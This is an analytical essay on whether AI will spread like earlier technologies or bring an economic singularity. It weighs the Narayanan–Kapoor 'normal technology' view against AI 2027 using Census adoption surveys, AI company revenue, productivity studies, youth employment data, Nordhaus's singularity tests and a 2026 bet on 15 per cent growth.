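The two sides also disagree about how to measure use. According to a study that both discuss, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If it made those hours 25 per cent more productive, labour productivity rose by between 0.125 and 0.875 per cent. Alexander and his colleagues answer that time is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. They add that a government official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one sitting. Some news outlets suspected this had happened in April 2025, but the government denied it. Hours of use are a good guide to how much AI adds to output,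 but they don't adequately measure its influence on a few important decisions.

AI could also do much of the work of adopting AI. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their work, and an AI agent might eventually do that job. A shortage of people who knew how to design the new factories caused many of the delays in electrification, and such expertise could become cheap. Alexander and his colleagues also think that a system as general as a chatbot is easier to fit into people's work, because they can consult it as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

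Other delays occur even where expertise is available. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the problems this causes. Narayanan and Kapoor blame poor coordination and slow institutions, which a better plan wouldn't fix by itself. They also observe that in law and scientific research, faster work often just intensifies competition. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many briefs, neither gains an advantage and the judge has more to read.

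New firms may adopt AI without waiting for old ones to change. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes the trading firm Citadel Securities, which warns against confusing a technology that can improve itself with adoption that speeds itself up. "Schumpeterian displacement" refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described capitalism as a process in which new businesses with better methods destroy older ones. A slow law firm can't hold up the adoption of AI for long if a new firm built around AI takes its clients.

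David's evidence supports this, since the expanding industries electrified first. But displacement takes time too. Amazon started in 1994 with a much better way of selling books, and thirty years later online sales were still about a sixth of American retail sales. Displacement also works badly where the law limits who can compete, as in hospitals, schools and courts. It probably shortens the lag by years in software and advertising but by very little in medicine.

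### A technology that needs no adopters

People operated every technology in Comin and Hobijn's sample. Electric motors couldn't redesign factories, so the pace of electrification depended on how quickly people learned and reorganised. If an AI system could do everything those people did, including the reorganising, adoption would no longer depend on their pace. A company could take on such a system as it takes on a new employee, or the system could run a new company.

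In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with the main writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the normal-technology view will have failed if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade.

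This agreement rests on how automation has worked until now. When a machine takes over one task, people move to the remaining tasks, which then limit how fast the work gets done. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides cite projections that the profession will grow for decades. He doesn't attribute this growth to any known skill at which radiologists still beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Strong AGI would by definition also be better than people at the remaining tasks, so people would have no tasks to move to.

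The remaining dispute is about how anyone could build such a system. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* notes that in *AI 2027* superintelligence develops in a laboratory in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think AI advances through rough feedback between research and everyday use. They think AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did, so strong AGI would arrive only as fast as society lets AI practise.

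Alexander and his colleagues object that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They argue that self-driving cars were delayed because the software needed so much data, and that nothing suggests AI must always need more than a person does. The comparison leaves out the sixteen years a teenager has already spent learning how objects and people move, but it does show that not every learner needs two decades of practice on the road. If AI learns more from each example, the feedback loop from use to research will shorten, and Narayanan and Kapoor have not shown why that couldn't happen.

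An AI company can also use its own systems without waiting for anyone else. Alexander and his colleagues expect the most important early adopters to be the AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. The laboratories have few regulations to satisfy and know better than anyone how to use the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that improving a model's design can't remove obstacles outside it, such as the need for real-world experience or permission to act. It is uncertain whether recursive self-improvement has already begun, but they admit in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens.

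The adoption of earlier technologies could remain a good guide to AI even if AI systems learned to improve themselves in a laboratory. If the result were a system that was brilliant at mathematics and programming but still needed people to supply its data and carry out its plans, its effects on hospitals and factories would still be delayed until people did that work. Earlier technologies would stop being a good guide only if self-improvement produced something like strong AGI, which could do the work itself. Self-improvement matters to the argument mainly because it could produce such a system without decades of practice in the outside world.

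Harmful uses are another exception, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. In a May 2026 post in their newsletter, they write that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument about the economy depends on that process, but their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. Slow adoption of AI by hospitals is therefore no reassurance about computer crime. Slow adoption by defenders could even make such crime worse.

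### Which observations would tell the two views apart?

Most of the events expected before 2029 would not settle the dispute. In July 2025, several people who later signed a joint statement spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. All the signatories thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on nearly all the leading benchmarks, even ARC-AGI-3, so the rapid rise in scores on that test during 2026 is not evidence for either side. None of them would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.

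Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more with *AI 2027* about what comes later. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, while three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. The common ground has probably shrunk since, because forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates earlier during 2026. *AI 2027* also predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

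Makrehchi proposes a test that separates the two views. If labour markets, schools and the law adapt to AI within years, that is evidence of continuity, and if AI overwhelms them within months, a break becomes more likely. But the evidence would arrive too late to help much with preparation. Kapoor and Narayanan want to turn their system for evaluating AI agents into an early warning of when agents can do work that would transform a particular field. They consider this ability necessary for large effects but not always sufficient.

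Narayanan and Kapoor think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. A compromise between 45 years and two, for instance, would match neither their picture of the future nor their critics'. A forecaster would do better to estimate how likely strong AGI is by a given date, then use the history of adoption for the case where it doesn't arrive and another method for the case where it does.

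Ohm thinks the burden of proof lies with those who expect the coming decades to be unlike anything before, because societies have absorbed many new technologies. That is reasonable for a chatbot in a law firm. It is less convincing for strong AGI, since both sides agree that such a system would not behave like those technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the essay it criticizes is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Critics of Kurzweil make the same accusation against his readers, and it is a weak argument in both cases.

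The history of adoption also has no precedent for strong AGI that could be used to predict when it will arrive. In an earlier newsletter post, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that a forecaster with neither a reference class nor a well-grounded theory can only guess, even with an excellent record on other questions. They were criticising estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction, but the same objection applies to confident forecasts of when strong AGI will arrive, including their own expectation that people will keep an advantage in many jobs for 50 years.

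## What do the figures on AI's adoption and effects show so far?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to reach people quickly but firms to take decades to reorganise around it, which implies that output should hardly have changed by now. People who forecast a singularity mostly expect little change in output by 2026 too, because they think the economy will change only after machines take over research. Many current figures therefore fit both views, though a few help distinguish them.

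Kurzweil's economic forecast is hard to check yet. In 2005 he wrote that the debts Americans worried about would "seem like a molehill by 2040". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that more than half of that period has passed and asks whether any of the forecast feels true. But if growth accelerates, most of it comes near the end, so a disappointing first half is only weak evidence against him.

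### Three versions of one question

The US Census Bureau has the longest regular record of AI use by firms. Every two weeks it sends a survey to 200,000 businesses, which from September 2023 asked whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that had was 3.7 per cent that autumn and 5.4 per cent in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, that the share rose by 3.9 points, or 68 per cent, in the year to September 2025, which puts it at about 9.6 per cent.

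In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau began asking firms about AI "in any of its business functions", and the share reporting AI use immediately nearly doubled, to 17.3 per cent. Joining the earlier and later figures into one series would therefore show a jump in use that did not happen. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 17 to 20 per cent for December to May. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the same survey, shows the share reaching 21.8 per cent in late July and 24.6 per cent in early October.

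The wording then changed again when an executive order made the Census Bureau ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the first results, the share of firms answering yes fell slightly to 24.2 per cent. The share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, which cautions that the new name may not be the cause. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share answering yes rose from 27 to 28 per cent.

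The two longer series can still be compared by their pace. New technologies often spread along an S-curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant factor each year. That ratio grew about 1.66-fold a year on the old question from 2023 to 2025, and at the same rate on the broader one. The exact match is partly luck, but it gives no sign that adoption is speeding up or slowing down. At this pace, half of American firms will use AI by the end of 2028.

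Electric motors' share of the power in American factories rose more slowly between 1899 and 1919 than AI use has among firms. The ratio of electric to other power grew by 17 per cent a year. At these rates, going from 5 to 25 per cent takes AI under four years and took motors about twelve. The comparison favours AI, because a firm counts as a user if it used AI once in a fortnight, whereas motors were measured by the share of power they supplied.

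This is some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's picture, but with a shorter lag. Alexander and his colleagues suggested that AI could do much of the work of adopting AI. If that were happening on a large scale, the ratio should be growing faster each year, and so far it isn't.

Short-term changes in this survey's results can mislead. In September 2025 a chart by the investment firm Apollo showed AI use among companies with at least 250 employees falling from about 14 to 12 per cent, which looked like the start of a longer decline. On the broader question, Willison's average for companies of that size rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October.

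In early October, 27.6 per cent of health and social care businesses said they used AI, more than the national share, although safety concerns might be expected to slow adoption there. But the figure covers use in "any business function", which includes billing and appointment letters, so it doesn't show how many clinics rely on AI for diagnosis.

### Why other surveys give much higher numbers

According to Allen, only 0.9 per cent of American firms have at least 250 employees, but those firms employ 56 per cent of workers.

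Measures of AI adoption can differ widely for the same economy. An economy might have 99 firms with 5 workers each and one with 505. If the large firm and 17 of the small ones use AI, 18 per cent of firms use it, and 59 per cent of workers have an employer that does. If half the workers in those firms use AI themselves, about 30 per cent of all workers use it. If each of them uses it for one hour in a 40-hour week, that is 0.7 per cent of all working hours.

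The real surveys differ in the same way. The table uses Allen's figures and one from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

| What the figure counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the last two weeks | December 2025 | 18% |
| The same, counting each firm by its number of workers | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 41% |
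| US workers who used it daily in the past week | November 2025 | 12% |
| US workers whose firm uses a language model, according to executives | November 2025 | 54% |
| US workers whose firm uses any AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |

Allen thinks most of the differences probably come from whether surveys count firms or workers, but this doesn't seem to hold for the widest gap. Weighting firms by their number of workers raises the Census figure by only 14 points, to 32 per cent, still 46 points below the executives' 78 per cent. Much of the rest must come from who answers and what they count as use. Executives may know more about their firms, but Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to report AI as an efficiency measure.

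Adoption figures also depend on who is surveyed. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on an August survey of small businesses by Goldman Sachs, but all the respondents had been through the bank's own training programme. Only 15 per cent of them had fully built AI into their core operations.

### How deeply do people use it?

The depth of use bears more directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of firms use AI, but that executives use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) measures use by task. The share of workers doing a task who use AI for it is at least a fifth for more than 40 per cent of tasks, but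 at least half for fewer than 3 per cent.

Large companies are scaling AI agents fastest. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's summary of McKinsey's annual survey, reports that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion are scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. So far, this doesn't fit the idea that small new firms built around AI will replace slow old ones, although Yotzov and colleagues found higher use among younger firms.

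Only 37 per cent of McKinsey's respondents reported that AI had raised profits before interest and tax. This is consistent with both views, since firms may be paying now for benefits that come later. McKinsey also found that 32 per cent had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI, a quick change in how firms work.

Bick, Blandin and Deming found that by late 2024 people had taken up generative AI at work as fast as they took up the personal computer, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. The best measure of how deeply people have adopted it is probably the share of all working hours it assists, which was between 1 and 5 per cent.

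Their survey also asks workers who used AI how many extra hours they would have needed without it. By this measure, AI saved 1.62 per cent of all American working hours in early 2025 and 2.16 per cent in early 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database.

Though small, these figures are evidence against the lowest forecasts based on past technologies. Acemoglu's ten-year estimate amounts to AI saving about 1.2 per cent of all labour, and workers already report saving nearly twice that. They may exaggerate, since people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI. But even if the true saving were only a little over half of what they report, it would already match what Acemoglu expected after a decade.

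Still, none of these figures shows explosive growth. The time saved with AI grew by a third in a year, and even if that rate holds, it won't reach a tenth of working hours until about 2031.

### What customers pay

Spending on AI has grown much faster than the number of people who use it. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. Anthropic put its annualised revenue at about $1 billion at the start of 2025. By the end of July 2026 the figure had passed $65 billion, according to Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*.

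These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so it exceeds what a growing company earned over the past year. Reuters relied on one unnamed source. In August 2026 a press report put OpenAI's figure above $40 billion, and by late September another, also from unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. OpenAI may have grown that fast in six weeks, or the two reports may have counted different things. Some of the revenue also comes from AI start-ups spending their investors' money.

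Young technology companies sometimes triple their revenue in a year. Google's more than tripled between 2002 and 2003, from about $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion, and then grew more slowly each year. OpenAI tripled its revenue from a base about fourteen times as large as Google's. If the reports are roughly right, Anthropic's growth has no obvious precedent for a company of its size.

Spending on AI can grow faster than adoption because a few customers buy very large amounts. A programmer who runs agents all day may cost her employer more than a thousand colleagues who each ask a chatbot a question, but a survey of users counts each person once. Counts of paying firms don't show these differences in spending either. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. The data appear to come from Ramp, a corporate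 card provider, whose customers can't be typical, since only about a quarter of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI.

AI revenue distinguishes between the two views better than most of these figures. Its growth is hard to reconcile with a forty-year wait for large effects, because firms don't usually triple their spending on something that barely helps them, although they have overpaid for new technologies before. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported revenues this summer came to roughly a third of one per cent of American output, and three more triplings would bring them to about 9 per cent. Within a few years, either the growth must slow sharply or the economy must look very different.

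### Do people produce more?

Software developers have used AI more heavily than almost anyone, so its effects should appear first in their work. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* cites three field experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer, in which developers with an AI assistant submitted about 26 per cent more code changes a week.

AI can increase coding much more than it increases finished software. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

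A bottleneck could produce this pattern. If writing code was originally a little over a third of the work, people who wrote it 2.8 times as fast, but still decided what to build, tested it and fixed it at the old speed, would release 1.3 times as much. Some of the extra code may also be less useful. Either way, the finding supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the present, though it would stop doing so if agents took over the testing and deciding.

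The effects are harder to find across whole firms. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives surveyed expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year.

The time-saving data give nearly the same result. SmartBrief reports an estimate that saving 1.6 per cent of hours raises labour productivity by about 1.3 per cent. At that ratio, the rise in time saved between early 2025 and early 2026 would add about 0.4 points to productivity growth that year. American productivity growth often changes by more than a point from year to year, so an effect this small could easily go unnoticed in official statistics. A flat productivity series therefore fits both views, but growth several points above normal for a few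 years would not fit the normal-technology view.

### Young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used payroll records to look for early job losses among young workers. Their August 2026 update found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers.

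AI would plausibly affect beginners first, since they often do the routine parts of a job, such as simple programs and first drafts. But other causes could explain part of the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies, which employ many young programmers, ended their rapid pandemic hiring.

Surveys of managers disagree widely on how often AI has led to job cuts. Mynavi News' *過去1年間でAIの雇用への影響が深刻化* (2026) reports a poll of 1,287 business leaders in nine countries, in which 54 per cent said that AI had led to cuts in junior staff. In the same poll, 53 per cent said that companies use AI to justify efficiency drives, job cuts or hiring freezes, so it is unclear how many of the cuts AI caused. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 6 per cent of the small businesses using AI had reduced staff because of it, and 5 per cent had added jobs. According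 to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026), only 4.5 per cent of American adults said in June 2025 that their household had used AI instead of hiring a person.

A gap confined to young people in a few occupations fits both views. Earlier technologies also destroyed particular jobs, and employers can stop hiring beginners without reorganising anything else. Strong AGI would match experienced workers as well as beginners, so which ages are affected is more informative than the size of the gap. Falling employment among people in their forties in the same occupations would be much better evidence that people were running out of tasks to move to.

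### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) proposes a way to look for a singularity in economic statistics before it arrives. He defines a singularity as the point at which growth passes 20 per cent a year. He starts from the fact that "the economy does not run on bits alone". Production also needs labour, energy and materials, so cheaper computing matters only as far as it can replace them.

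Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms replace labour with computing. Suppose computing becomes 10 per cent cheaper compared with labour. If firms respond by using about 20 per cent more of it per worker, the elasticity is 2 and computing's share of spending rises. If they use only 5 per cent more, the elasticity is 0.5, the share falls, and labour ends up limiting growth. Quiggin argued for the second case in 2005, on the grounds that firms find ever less valuable uses for cheap computing.

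Growth can accelerate without limit in Nordhaus's model only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour stays above 1. Computers then do a growing share of production, and because an economy can add computers faster than workers, higher output leads to further growth. Growth explodes only after about 70 years in his simulation with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year.

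Nordhaus recognizes that AI might differ from steam or electricity because it could replace workers entirely. Cutting the number of pilots in a plane from two to one doubles the output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite. He uses six tests to look for signs that this kind of replacement is happening across the economy. The table compares his results with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's update of 1 July 2026, *Tracking the economic singularity*.

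| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Ambiguous | Left out as too hard to measure |
| Faster productivity growth | Fails | No change |
| Rising share of income for owners of capital | Passes, with a singularity around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Fails | Left out, as the ratio could fall instead |
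| Rising share of computers and software in capital | Passes, with a singularity more than 100 years away | Strong evidence on one measure, mild on two |
| Hidden productivity growth outside computing | Fails | Left out for lack of data |

Nordhaus got his dates by extending the trends in straight lines. Capital's share of income had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, and he calculated when it would reach 80 per cent, the level at which growth takes off in his simulation. But the process he was testing for would make the share rise faster and faster. His straight-line method leaves out this acceleration, so it can't show that the singularity is a century away.

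A Stanford team led by Erik Brynjolfsson added indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of twelve. They rate two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, and see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The neutral indicators include output and both measures of productivity.

The two strong ratings deserve little weight as evidence about AI. The team compares each indicator with the range it would probably have stayed in if its trend had stopped in 2010. An indicator can therefore count as strong evidence just by continuing a decades-long rise, as both of these did. Capital's share was already rising when Nordhaus wrote, years before ChatGPT.

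The indicators with mild ratings fit AI's timing better. Information-processing equipment has recently regained a share of business equipment last seen in the early 2000s, whereas Nordhaus had been surprised to find the share of computers falling. Electricity generation has also picked up slightly. Both changes would be expected when companies build data centres. But these indicators measure the building of AI rather than its results, and an investment bubble would also raise them.

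Phil Trammell, an economist on the Stanford team, warns that output may be a poor way to detect AI's effects. He told Epoch AI that "real GDP is not a quantity". Statisticians calculate its growth by weighting the growth of each good by its share of spending, so a good that becomes a thousand times more plentiful can add little to measured growth if its price collapses. Nordhaus found that American consumers shifted their spending slightly away from the goods whose prices fell fastest, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

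### A bet on 15 per cent growth

In August 2026 economists and AI forecasters bet on their disagreement over growth. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms, which the economist Benjamin Moll helped arrange. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and a partner. MacAskill's side wins if real American output per person grows by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. The growth has to be above the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not count.

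The odds imply a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth. Each side should think the odds favour it, so MacAskill's side presumably puts the chance above 20 per cent and Moll's side below. MacAskill's side may put it well above, because they would collect their winnings in a world where most people were suddenly much richer and $240,000 mattered less. The post sides with Moll but says that neither side is bluffing.

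Fifteen per cent is close to the 20 per cent that Nordhaus used to define a singularity, and MacAskill's side thinks there is a real chance of it within about seven years. The other side can rely on the past trend without explaining why AI will disappoint, since output per person in the United States has usually grown by around 2 per cent a year. The productivity gains that executives expect would add less than half a point to that. The bet can therefore distinguish between the two views, which present figures can't do, but a win for Moll would rule out only the fastest version of the singularity. AI could still add several points to growth every year, far more than electricity did.

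In Empiricrafting's podcast interview *Alex Imas*, the University of Chicago behavioural economist discusses whether AI could shrink the economy by causing demand to collapse, a possibility neither side is betting on. People who lose their wages to machines buy less, and the owners of the machines may not spend enough to make up the difference. If demand did collapse, Moll would win the bet even if AI had taken over much of the work. Imas also thinks there may be a large future for goods that people value for the human part in them, which machines can't supply however cheap they become.
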